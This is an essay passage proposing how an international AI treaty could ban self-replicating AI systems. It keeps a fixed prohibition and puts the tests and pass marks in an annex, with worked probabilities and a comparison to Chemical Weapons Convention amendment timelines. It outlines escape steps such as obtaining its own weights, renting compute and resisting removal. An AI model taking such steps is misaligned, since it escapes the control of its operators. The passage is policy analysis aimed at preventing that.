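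The most useful idea to take from the Chemical Weapons Convention is to keep the prohibition fixed and let the test change. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 seem to have wanted something similar. They wrote their red lines as absolute bans, but IDAIS records that they also wanted testing to "keep pace with rapid AI development", partly by automating it.

The main text of a treaty could, for example, ban developing or running an AI system that can copy itself, without explicit human approval, onto computers outside its operator's control. Changing that ban would require a full amendment. An annex would set out the tests, such as whether a system can obtain its own weights, rent computing power, install a working copy and keep that copy running when people try to remove it.

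The pass mark belongs in the annex because it depends on how widely people use the system. Let p be the chance that one attempt at self-copying succeeds, and n the number of attempts made in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts may look safe in a laboratory. But if copies of it make 1,000 attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the chance of success per attempt would have to be under about one in 100,000. If use grew tenfold, that limit would have to be ten times stricter to maintain the same prohibition.

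Checking such a pass mark directly would soon become impractical. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in 100,000, evaluators would need about 300,000 attempts without a success. They would probably have to test the separate steps instead, and revise those tests as systems learned new ways to complete the steps. A treaty with one test fixed in its main text would be out of date almost immediately.

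The annex must not become a complete definition of what is forbidden, or the developer of a system that passed every test and then spread across the internet could claim to have obeyed the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because a poison can be illegal without being on a schedule. But the convention can rely on what people intend to do with a chemical, and a developer whose system escapes may not have intended any harm. An AI treaty therefore has to forbid an ability or an outcome, so it depends more on good tests than the chemical ban does.

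An adjustable test also makes the prohibition easier for opponents to undermine, since they can weaken the test in the annex without changing the ban itself. Making the test easier to tighten than to loosen would be one protection. For example, a two-thirds vote might be enough to add a stricter test, while removing one would require consensus.

Speed would be a bigger problem. Even if nobody objects, the procedure for changing the chemical weapons schedules can take 360 days: 90 for the Council's recommendation, 90 for objections and 180 before the change takes effect. The Novichok agents were added in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first said the model might have reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks. An AI treaty would need a technical body that could put a new test into force within days, which governments could then confirm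 or cancel. Governments that reject international control of AI would find that power especially hard to accept.
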